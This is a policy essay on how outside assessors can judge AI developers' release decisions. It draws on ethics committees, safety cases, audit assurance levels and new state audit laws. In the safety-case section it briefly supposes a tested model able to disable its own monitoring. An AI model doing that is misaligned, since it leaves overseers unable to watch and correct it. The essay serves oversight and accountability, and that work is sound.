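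A fair procedure can reach a bad decision. A health service could publish its reasons, hear every appeal and still refuse women a treatment. If accountability for reasonableness were pure procedural justice, that refusal would be fair. Rid argues that Daniels can't accept this, because Daniels still believes in equal opportunity. But accountability for reasonableness also differs from dividing a cake or holding a criminal trial, which need a definite right answer that the relevance condition doesn't supply. Daniels defines relevant reasons in several ways, one of them circular, and good reasons for and against providing a chemotherapy would both qualify.

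Rid's solution is "constrained pure procedural justice", in which an independent standard first rules out some options, such as discrimination by race or sex, and a fair procedure then settles the choice among the rest. This fits frontier AI well. Baseline norms can rule out releasing a model without the safeguards the company promised, while the company uses a deliberative procedure to choose between, for example, a limited release to security firms and a three-month delay. An assessor can then fail a company for choosing a forbidden option, even if it deliberated carefully.

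The company may still choose unwisely among the permitted options, and an assessor should penalise it if it refused to reopen the decision when new evidence came in. Rid also worries that the conditions may not ensure that similar cases get similar treatment. A developer could give great weight to defenders' needs in March and hardly any in May, and publish sensible reasons both times. The assessor should therefore read several decisions together.

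Researchers have used the framework to assess real organisations. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* describes a plan to evaluate the groups that bought local health care in England, using an audit tool based on the framework. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* reviewed 16 studies that evaluated how health organisations set priorities, 12 of which used the framework. Eleven studies assessed only procedures, two assessed only consequences, and three assessed both. The framework is usable, but this research provides little evidence on whether it leads to better decisions.

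### How research committees work

Research ethics committees have much more experience of stopping projects. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes the 67 committees that review health research in England. Each has up to 18 members, including medical experts and laypeople, and meets monthly to consider about six studies in four hours. The committee invites the researchers to answer questions, and considers the study's scientific value, the fairness of recruitment, the balance of risks and benefits, and whether volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to. It can approve the study, reject it or ask for changes first. A manager takes minutes and writes to the researchers with the points they must address.

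The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) has separate sections on a review board's membership, its criteria for approval, its power to suspend research and its records. Under American law, officials at an institution such as a university can reject a study that the board approved, but they can't approve one that it rejected.

American animal research committees have a similar power. For laboratories under federal health policy, a committee needs at least five members, including a vet, a scientist who works with animals, someone whose main concerns are outside science, and someone with no ties to the institution. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, the facility's chief executive appoints the members, who generally may not dictate how scientists design or conduct experiments. The committee must consider the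 value and design of the research, the reasons for the kind and number of animals used, and the pain involved.

The committee can also stop work it has already approved. UConn Health's *Notification of Suspension of Protocols* gives one ground, which is that the researcher isn't doing what the application described. UC Davis' *Protocol Suspension* requires a meeting and a majority vote of the quorum, after which the responsible official must correct the problem and report it to the authorities where appropriate. The University of Maryland's *Suspension of Animal Use Activities* (2021) also lets its responsible official halt any animal work without waiting for the committee. An AI developer could copy this arrangement, because a committee that takes a week to assemble would be too slow if a model were already attacking someone's network.

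The committees keep minutes of who attended and what they discussed. According to eCFR, a majority must sign the reports on the institution's animal programme, and the reports must include any minority views. The University of Mississippi's *Minority Views* explains that a dissenter can ask for a note in the minutes or write a full opinion, which goes to the responsible official and the federal oversight office. Such opinions are rare because most committees reach a compromise, but the option still matters because it lets a dissenter take an objection to people outside the committee.

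### Different committees, different answers

These committees have rules, records and power, but they often disagree about the same study. Trace and Kolstoe analysed the minutes of three exercises in which English committees reviewed an identical application. They defined a "top theme" as one that more than half the committees raised, and scored each committee by the share of its themes that were top themes. A committee that raised only top themes would score 1. The last column in the table is calculated from the opinions.

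| Study under review | Committees | Opinions | Average consistency score | Chance that two committees picked at random gave different opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 asked for changes, 6 rejected it | 0.23 | 51% |
| "Safer sleep boxes" for babies who share their parents' bed | 20 | 15 asked for changes, 5 rejected it | 0.35 | 39% |
| Blood transfusion practices for premature babies | 12 | 9 approved it in the end, 3 rejected it | 0.32 | 41% |

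The scores probably make the committees look worse than they are, because a committee that notices a real danger the others missed gets a lower score for it. In the exercises on herbs and sleep boxes, the committees also couldn't question the researchers, who might have answered some of the objections. The study of premature babies was more realistic, because a researcher was available to answer questions and the committees didn't know they were being compared. The split there was clearly over enrollment, since all three committees that rejected the study objected to enrolling babies by default and letting parents opt out.

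Rawls's distinction helps to interpret the disagreement. If there was one right opinion on the herbal trial, as there is one right verdict in a criminal trial, then at least six of the fifteen committees got it wrong. If reasonable people could go either way, perhaps none of them were wrong. Even then, the researchers have a fair complaint, because the decision on their project depended on which committee happened to receive it. Trace and Kolstoe couldn't tell from the minutes why some committees rejected the herbal trial while others only asked for changes.

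American animal committees did even worse. The psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog collected the three most recent animal behaviour protocols from each of 50 committees and sent each protocol to a second committee. According to *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, agreement between the two committees was no better than chance, even for protocols with the most severe procedures. The second committees tended to be harsher, but this didn't fully explain the low agreement. *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001) also reports that reviewers judged 61 per cent of the 150 protocols to be hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the animals they used.

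Varga (2013) reports in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* that Plous and Herzog's reviewers disagreed on every aspect of the protocols except the expected pain, for which they had detailed criteria. Varga also describes an earlier study by Rebecca Dresser, in which 32 committees reviewed four invented protocols. The committees generally agreed that researchers should reduce the animals' pain, but agreed less on whether the experiments were justified. Written criteria therefore seem to help where people already share a standard. A developer's committee will probably find it easier to agree on which safeguards a model needs than on whether to release it.

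Inconsistent decisions also tempt applicants to ask again after a rejection. If the researchers on the herbal trial could have applied to three of the fifteen committees at random, they would have had a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one that didn't reject the trial. A developer with only one committee can get the same effect by changing its members or resubmitting a slightly different plan until the committee approves. An assessor should therefore ask for records of every time the company sought approval, including the meeting that approved the release.

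### Telling a good committee from a bad one

Varga found only 19 empirical studies of animal ethics committees and sorted them by Donabedian's categories of structure, process and outcome. The few studies of outcomes mostly counted approvals, though one examined whether researchers complied. She concluded that almost nothing was known about how well the committees protect animals.

Approval rates are a poor measure of a committee's quality. Swedish committees approved the great majority of applications between 1989 and 2000, but they approved 18.1 per cent of them only after changes, most of which were meant to make the experiments less painful or distressing. A high approval rate could mean that the committee was weak, or that researchers dropped their worst ideas before applying because they knew the committee would object. The changes are better evidence because they show what the committee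 did. An assessor of an AI developer should therefore ask for cases in which the internal committee delayed a release or made the company add a safeguard. If there are none in three years of rapid releases, the committee probably has little effect on the company's decisions.

Membership is easier to check. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) examined 21 leading institutions and found that animal researchers made up 67 per cent of the average committee and 93 per cent of the chairs. Only about 10 per cent of members came from outside. The paper also reports that the committees in Plous and Herzog's study had approved 98 per cent of their own institutions' protocols. One of the authors' affiliations is People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which campaigns against animal research, but the membership figures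 come from official rosters. A researcher who votes on a colleague's project may later need that colleague's vote. Similarly, a safety manager at an AI company decides whether to approve a product team's launch and then has to work with that team on the next one.

In Sweden, by contrast, laypeople and animal welfare experts make up half of each committee, and according to *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement*, local political parties and animal welfare organisations choose the laypeople. A member whom the institution didn't choose may find it easier to object. The experts at that forum wanted more community members, though one warned that adding people doesn't automatically add different views.

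Outsiders can also watch a committee at work. *A ‘good’ ethical review* (Douglas-Jones, 2015) follows a network that assesses research ethics committees in Asia. A team of four to six surveyors, along with local trainees, spends three days reading files and minutes, interviewing members and watching the committee review a real protocol. Watching the review gives the surveyors a better idea of whether members challenge each other than minutes alone could. But the surveyors are unpaid volunteers from committees that have been through the same process, and many are friends of the people they assess. This probably makes committees more open with them, though it must also make failing a committee harder.

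### A checklist for developers

Research committees are an imperfect model for AI. Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that AI development lacks medicine's shared aim of helping the patient, long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Developers have taken on some new legal duties since then, but most of his argument still holds. A doctor on a hospital committee has obligations to patients that her employer can't cancel, while an engineer on a release committee usually has no comparable obligations beyond the job. Written protections for committee members who say no are therefore more necessary at an AI developer than at a hospital.

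The checklist combines Daniels and Sabin's conditions with the practices of research committees.

| Item | What an assessor should look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The question | A written question that includes delay and refusal among the options, asked before the company announces a date | The committee considers only how to launch |
| Attendance | Named roles, a quorum, specialists in the danger concerned and at least one outsider | The main critic was away and nobody postponed the meeting |
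| Independence | Most members have no pay or promotion riding on the launch, and the product side doesn't appoint them | The head of product chairs the meeting |
| Evidence | Full test results, including failed and unfinished tests, with time to read them | Members saw only a summary by the launch team |
| Reasons and dissent | Reasons written at the time, and objections in the dissenters' own words | Every decision was unanimous |
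| Power to halt | The committee can stop training, internal use or release, and a named person can do so alone in an emergency | The committee can only advise |
| Override | A named person, written reasons and a prompt report to the board | The chief executive can overrule a refusal without explaining why |
| Appeal | Staff and outsiders can submit new evidence, and someone must answer by a set date | The company never reopens a decision after launch |

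An assessor can check many of these requirements from documents, but will also need interviews to check independence and evidence. A member whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch may still own shares that will rise if it succeeds, so the assessor should ask about shares as well as pay. The people who ran the tests can say whether the committee saw the worst results.

The rule on who can override the committee is probably the most important. If a developer copied American research boards exactly, its chief executive could cancel a release that the committee had approved but could not release a model that the committee had rejected. Companies will object that this gives a small group control over the business, and that an overcautious committee could do harm by holding back a useful defensive tool. Letting the board of directors, but not the chief executive, reverse a refusal would be a reasonable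 compromise.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published

These companies all describe their internal decision-making in their safety frameworks, but some give far more detail than others. The table draws on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 onward, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. "Not public" means the framework doesn't give the answer.

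| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Whether a model has reached a threshold, and whether its safeguards are sufficient | Whether the benefits justify the remaining risk | Whether the safety case for a dangerous capability is adequate |
| Attendance | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company; quorum not public | A designated officer, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in some cases; quorum not public | An "appropriate governance function"; members not public |
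| Independence | Company leadership appoints the group; members' financial interests not public | The trust's members have no financial stake; others' interests not public | Not public |
| Evidence | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports on models, threats and safeguards | The safety case and test results |
| Reasons and dissent | The company records the group's reasoning; treatment of dissent not public | Risk Reports give reasons; treatment of dissent not public | Not public |
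| Power to halt | The group recommends and leadership decides | The company promises to delay in certain conditions | The governance function must find the safety case adequate before release |
| Override | Leadership can reject the group's advice, and the board can reverse leadership | The board and the trust must both approve some decisions | Not public |
| Appeal | Staff can raise concerns; no appeal for outsiders | Staff can raise concerns; no appeal for outsiders | Not public |

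OpenAI describes the clearest chain of decisions. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the result. But the group is much weaker than a research ethics committee, because leadership can release a model against the group's advice or decide without its participation. The board could reverse the decision, but it would have to act against the company's executives, perhaps after millions of people had started using the model.

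Anthropic has a stronger check, the trust's approval, for when its case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with rivals. But somebody at Anthropic first has to judge whether the case depends on that comparison heavily enough. An assessor should therefore read the Risk Reports that didn't go to the trust for approval and check whether they relied on the same comparison, worded differently.

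Google DeepMind requires approval before release, which sounds firmer than OpenAI's advisory arrangement. But it has stopped naming its internal councils, so outsiders can't tell whether the people who approve a safety case are independent of those who want to launch the model. The committee may be excellent, and an auditor with inside access could find out, but a rater without that access should give the company no credit for independence it hasn't described.

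The biggest gap in the three frameworks is that none guarantees that a member who opposes a release can put a minority opinion before the board, although American animal laboratories have done something similar for decades. Adding this guarantee would cost almost nothing and wouldn't give anyone a veto.

### Safety cases

A safety case, the written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, can give a committee something specific to deliberate about. For the hacking model, the main claim might be that releasing it to the public won't significantly increase serious break-ins. Smaller claims would support this, for example that the safeguards block most harmful requests, that the company will notice and ban persistent attackers, and that a thief couldn't easily steal the model. Each claim needs evidence, and critics can challenge any of them. If testers can get past the safeguards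 in an afternoon, everyone can see that the claim about blocking harmful requests fails.

This makes disagreements easier to resolve, or at least to identify. One committee member may doubt that the company can detect attackers who use many accounts, and more testing might settle that. Another may accept all the evidence but think that "significantly" allows too many break-ins. The second disagreement is about values, and the committee should record it as such so that nobody later describes the decision as purely technical.

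But a safety case can become paperwork. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had been the best opportunity to catch the dangerous design flaws. The people who prepared it largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so the work became a box-ticking exercise. The contractor left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". Officials had accepted the safety case, so an assessor who checked only that it existed would have been satisfied.

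The Nimrod safety case relied on a clean record, which is even weaker evidence that an AI catastrophe won't happen. The task of writing it also invited bias, since anyone asked to show that something is safe will look for reasons to think so. A developer can counter this by paying someone else to write the case against release and giving both documents to the committee. An assessor should then pick a few hazards and trace what happened to each. If a tester reported in March that the model could disable its own monitoring, the safety case should say what the company did about it. A note that "further work is required" isn't enough if the company released the model anyway.

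In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases before training. The timing matters because by the time a model is ready for release, the company has already spent a great deal on it, someone could have stolen it, and it could have done damage during training or testing. But nobody can test the finished model before training, so the safety case would have to rely on forecasts of the model's abilities, results from smaller models and evidence about how well the company can contain it. The committee should therefore approve only one stage of training at a time, state which results would end the approval, and require a new case if the model learns faster than expected. Without these limits, an early safety case could do more harm than good, because a company could later present it as permission for something nobody had foreseen.

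### Supplying armed forces

Whether to supply armed forces is one of the most contested decisions AI developers face. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. That July, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Some people think a company in a democracy has a duty to help defend it. Others think no company should help to kill people, or that military use will lead to a dangerous race. An accreditor who took either side would lose the other side's trust.

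Assessors in other fields have judged conduct within a disputed practice without first settling whether the practice is right. Meslin, Rager and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarks for ethically credible partnerships between industry and academic health centers*, did this for a research institute working with a large drug company. They noted that some critics regard any such partnership as unethical, and reserved judgment. They wrote 9 principles and 23 benchmarks for running one well, including freedom for scientists to work with others and no obligation to work outside their chosen field. The institute commissioned the work, and a sceptic could say that anyone who writes rules for a partnership has already partly accepted it. An AI accreditor would face the same criticism, and should say plainly that passing a company doesn't mean approving of its military work.

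*Considerations for applying bioethics norms to a biopharmaceutical industry setting* (2021) separates the question of whether a company may do something from the question of how it can do it ethically. Van Campen, Poplazarova and their colleagues, who have all worked in the drug industry, apply both questions first to general policy and then to each case. Sometimes whether something is acceptable depends on how it is done. Research on children, for instance, is acceptable only with special protections. Similarly, an executive who supports military use only if a human approves every strike would have to refuse a contract that doesn't guarantee this.

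Suppose that an army wants a model to sort satellite images and suggest targets. One developer accepts and another refuses. The assessor can ask both of them the same things:

- Did the company have a written policy on military work before the offer arrived, or did it rewrite its policy to fit the contract?
- Did the people who decided hear from experts on the laws of war, from engineers who know how often the model misidentifies objects, and from employees who opposed the deal?
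- Did the company test the model on this task, including with poor images and civilian vehicles?
- Does the contract state which uses are forbidden, and can the company find out about a breach and withdraw the model?
- Could employees decline to work on the project without damaging their careers?
- Did the company tell the public honestly what kind of work it does?

Both developers could pass. The one that refused could also fail, for example if its chief executive turned the army down overnight to avoid bad publicity, without anyone considering the soldiers or civilians whom better targeting might have protected. The questions about testing and withdrawal apply only to the developer that accepted, because only its model will help choose targets.

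Secrecy makes this assessment harder. The army may not let the company publish the contract, and engineers may not know how soldiers use the model once it is on a classified network. The company can still publish its general policy, the kinds of use it forbids and how it makes such decisions. An assessor with a security clearance could check the rest and publish a short conclusion. If the army won't allow even that, the assessor should report that no independent person could check the decision, and shouldn't give the company a passing grade based on trust.

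Appeal is the hardest condition to meet. A family living near a possible target has more at stake than anyone in the company, but it won't know about the decision and couldn't challenge it if it did. A developer could ask a humanitarian lawyer to argue for such people before it signs the contract, and could reopen the decision after credible reports of civilian deaths. These steps fall far short of consent, so even a company that meets every condition shouldn't claim that its procedure made the contract fair to those people.

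## Verifying that the procedures are followed

Suppose the company that released the hacking model says publicly, "Our safety board reviewed this release." That could be true even if the board met for ten minutes after the company had announced the launch date, saw only the launch team's summary, or approved a version that engineers changed a week later. An assessor needs evidence that the review took place as described and that the board could have stopped the launch before giving the company credit for it.

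### From weak evidence to strong

Public documents are the weakest evidence because the company decides what goes into them. They can show what the company promised, but rarely whether it kept those promises. A questionnaire is slightly better, since the assessor chooses the questions and can see which ones the company left blank. But the company's policy staff will probably write the answers, and they may not know whether their colleagues followed the procedures.

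An assessor can interview people who know whether the procedures were followed, such as the tester who ran the hacking evaluations. She may be afraid of losing her job for speaking openly, so the assessor should choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager in the room.

Internal records, such as minutes, test logs and the slides the board saw, have the advantage that people made them before they knew how the release would turn out. Staff who expect an auditor to read the minutes may write them with the auditor in mind, though, and an auditor usually reads only a sample. Suppose the company made 40 release decisions in a year and bypassed the board on four of them. If the auditor picks five files at random, the chance of missing all four is:

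$$\binom{36}{5} \Big/ \binom{40}{5} \approx 0.57$$

With 20 files, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If the company picks the files, the calculation is worthless.

Watching the board make a decision provides even stronger evidence, and surveyors already observe research ethics committees in Asia this way. Members may behave better when observed, but those who haven't read the test results will find it hard to discuss them convincingly throughout a two-hour meeting.

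Continuous monitoring uses software to record changes to a company's models and safeguards as they happen. It could show that the model running on Friday is not the one the board approved on Monday, which an observer at Monday's meeting could not have known. Assessors also need human observers, because software can't show whether the board's discussion was serious.

Brundage and colleagues recommend setting the frequency of each check by how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor model behaviour continuously. They would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the conclusion would lapse if those conditions changed. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be before an auditor has to reassess. If a company refuses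 access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

### What public documents showed about the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models, protecting the weights from theft and reporting on what the models could do. The White House created no mechanism for checking whether the companies kept these promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check this from outside the companies.

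Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording, and gave each of the 16 companies a 1 or a 0 on each indicator. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest. Two people giving out about the same share of points at random would have agreed roughly half the time, so 76 per cent is only moderate agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

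The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off date, came last with 13. The table shows where the companies did worst.

| What the companies had promised | What the researchers found in public documents |
|---|---|
| Protect model weights (three indicators) | Average of 17%; eleven companies scored zero |
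| Reward outsiders who report flaws (two indicators) | Average of 34%; eight companies scored zero |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Only Anthropic |
| Share non-public information with the government | Only OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Test for every kind of risk that the commitments name | Only OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Only Google and Inflection |
| Support initiatives that help citizens understand AI | None |

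(For model weights the paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but only 17 fits its own count of companies.)

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, which is different from a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept most of the others in private. Companies also have good reason to keep some security details secret. But Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider threat programme, and other companies could probably have done the same without helping a thief.

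High scores can mislead too. The commitment to label AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models counted as having kept it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

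A year after the first promises, *MIT Technology Review* had sent the seven original signatories a questionnaire about what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with the magazine's. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods relied on companies' descriptions of themselves.

The study is therefore best read as evidence of what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. It is a poor basis for ranking them now, especially since California's SB 53 has required large developers to describe how they protect their weights. Its main recommendation, that a commitment should specify both the goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it, is still useful. For example, a company that promises safety board reviews could also promise to publish the date of each review, the model version reviewed and the roles of the people who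 attended.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor with inside access can verify much more, but "audit" can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to years of surveillance. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The last column of the table applies each level to the claim that the safety board reviewed the release.

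| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could conclude about the safety board |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of one system, can switch safety filters off, reads a few internal documents and interviews key staff | Most of what the company states | The company has a board, staff say it reviewed the release, and nothing the auditor saw contradicts them |
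| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months at least. The auditor gets partial access to the internals of key systems, along with sample logs, decision records, unredacted safety cases and interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The records and interviews support the claim, the sampled test results were accurate, and the public is using the model that the board reviewed |
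| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years. The auditor can examine any model, process or decision, read relevant internal messages and monitor systems continuously | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The board made the decision, as the auditor saw at the time, and no other major model escaped review |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Permanent. Several independent teams inspect hardware, use logs that reveal tampering and make surprise visits | That nobody has a method of cheating unknown to the people who designed the checks | The same, even if the company was trying to deceive the auditors |

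An AAL-1 audit can find obvious contradictions between a company's policies and its documents, but it can't reliably detect a gap between the documents and what people do. It is useful for detecting dangerous model abilities that standard tests can reveal, but of little use for checking whether a safety board does its job. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at this level. METR saw the unredacted text, so it could at least say whether the redactions were reasonable.

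AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could properly check the claim about the board. The auditor compares release checklists and records of staff concerns with what people say in interviews, and repeats some of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent.

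An audit can also be accurate about what it examined and still give the wrong impression of the company. The board might have carefully reviewed the public version of the hacking model while staff were using a more powerful, less restricted version that the board had never discussed. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and it is their main reason for wanting auditors to examine the whole company.

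The two highest levels aren't yet feasible, mainly because auditors lack the technical tools. To rule out a hidden model, an auditor would need a reliable account of how the company used all its computing power, and nobody knows how to produce one that a determined company couldn't falsify. AAL-4 would also require ways to prove that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried out a system that lets outsiders test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Staff are also scarce, and Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist evaluation organisations probably employed only a few hundred people.

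Most of these obstacles, however, concern computers, and an outsider could attend the safety board's next meeting without any new technology. Brundage and colleagues place the observation of major decisions as they happen at AAL-3, together with much harder technical work, but an assessor interested mainly in procedures need not wait for that work. A developer that agrees to an AAL-2 audit could also let the auditor observe its release decisions at little extra cost.

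### Who will do the checking

Until 2026, outside checks of frontier developers depended mostly on the companies' consent, although the EU's code of practice asks its signatories to involve outside evaluators. Two American states have since passed laws on auditing, and several companies have made new promises. The table shows the situation in December 2026.

| Scheme | What the verifier checks | Against what standard | State in December 2026 |
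|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance by large frontier developers, including their internal controls and governance | The act, which requires each developer to follow its own safety framework | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Controls and processes that an AI company needs in order to comply with state law | State law, using methods that the auditor must document | Signed in September 2026; the state must set up the scheme in 2027 |
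| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Safety practices, from inside the company | Whatever terms the company and the evaluators agree | Voluntary promises, made in September 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, with an outside auditor | The accord, which is not legally binding | Signed in September 2026 |

#### Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require annual audits of frontier developers. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, identify any material deviations and recommend improvements where appropriate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version. It must also send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

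Part of the act takes effect a year before the audits begin. From January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the act bans material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework. A company could therefore break the law by falsely claiming to have held a review that its framework requires.

The audits will depend heavily on how developers write their frameworks. If a developer writes that its safety board reviews every release before launch, the auditor can check each release. There is much less to check if the developer mentions only "appropriate oversight", so the law gives a cautious company a reason to be vague.

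The industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms were capable of doing the audits. That reply does not address what standards the auditors should measure companies against. TechNet's objection is a good one when an auditor has to decide whether a safeguard is adequate, but much weaker when the auditor only has to check whether a promised review took place.

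Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that the reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege in the audits. Privilege can protect honest legal advice, but a company could also route its safety discussions through lawyers to keep them out of court. If the company withheld records as privileged, the auditor should say so in the report.

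#### California

California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, from 2029, only auditors on a state register may check whether an AI company's controls meet the requirements of state law. They may not audit their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must state whether the company followed its own safety standards and describe the audit's limitations.

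SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors than AB 1405 does. These auditors are approved by the state, must demonstrate expertise in AI risk, and must report each year on their methods and funding. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, the company's audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This may persuade some companies to pay for an audit, but how much protection it offers will be unclear until courts decide.

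Governor Newsom has ordered the state to publish the criteria for the higher tier by May 2027. His order also asked for expert advice by 16 November 2026 on placing approved auditors inside frontier companies and having them verify safety frameworks.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require more of auditors. Under the text published by Rep. Trahan's office, licensed verifiers would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks, governance and monitoring are adequate. This is closer to what the public wants to know, but it requires the judgements that TechNet complained about, so Congress or a regulator would have to define "adequate".

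#### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

Evaluators who work inside a company could attend the safety board's meetings, talk to testers and notice when pressure to meet a launch date starts to determine the conclusions. How much they can verify will depend on whether they may enter any meeting, publish criticism without permission and stay if the company wants to remove them. They may also grow too friendly with the people they assess. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, and moves them after at most seven years. But those inspectors work for the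 government, and the plants can't remove them.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. Including an auditor improves on the 2023 commitments, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would probably face little more than embarrassment. Outsiders would benefit most from an added promise to publish each auditor's name, terms of work and main findings.

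### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Some companies already point to certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard requires an organisation to have a management system for AI, including a policy, assigned responsibilities, a way of assessing risks, internal audits and a routine for correcting problems. An outside certification body examines documents and interviews staff before issuing the certificate. It normally returns for a smaller check each year and a full reassessment every three years.

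The certificate shows that the auditors found a working management system within a stated scope, but not that any model is safe. The standard sets no limit on a model's ability to help with break-ins or biological weapons, and the organisation largely chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The certificate's scope also matters, because a developer could certify a chatbot that it sells to businesses and leave out the team training its next model. The safety board might learn from the certificate only that the company has a documented review process and that auditors saw some records of it, which may not have included the file on the hacking model. An assessor should ask for the scope statement and the auditors' findings, since a certificate alone can give false reassurance, as it has with factories certified shortly before disasters.

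Mondaq reports that California must let companies reuse audits prepared for substantially similar requirements, which could include ISO/IEC 42001, but only after an analysis of what those audits left out.

### Who pays the auditor

Credit-rating agencies show what can go wrong when the companies being graded choose and pay the grader. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank that expected a poor grade from one agency could go to another. The agencies gave many of these securities their top grade. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Bad models of the housing market also contributed, but an agency that stood to lose customers had little reason to look for faults in its models.

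Auditors could be less independent in AI than in other fields because they have so few potential clients. In other fields, a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees is commonly considered a threat to the auditor's independence. An auditor with eight frontier developers as equal clients, and no other work, would get 12.5 per cent of its fees from each. Illinois requires developers to use an auditor without specified conflicts of interest, but still lets them hire their own.

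One remedy is for a public body to assign the auditor. The company would still pay, but it couldn't choose the auditor. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system, in which a board would assign credit rating agencies to rate complex securities. The final law required a study first, and regulators never set up the board. Auditors that get work regardless of quality have less reason to do it well, but the public body could address this by giving more work to those whose findings prove accurate.

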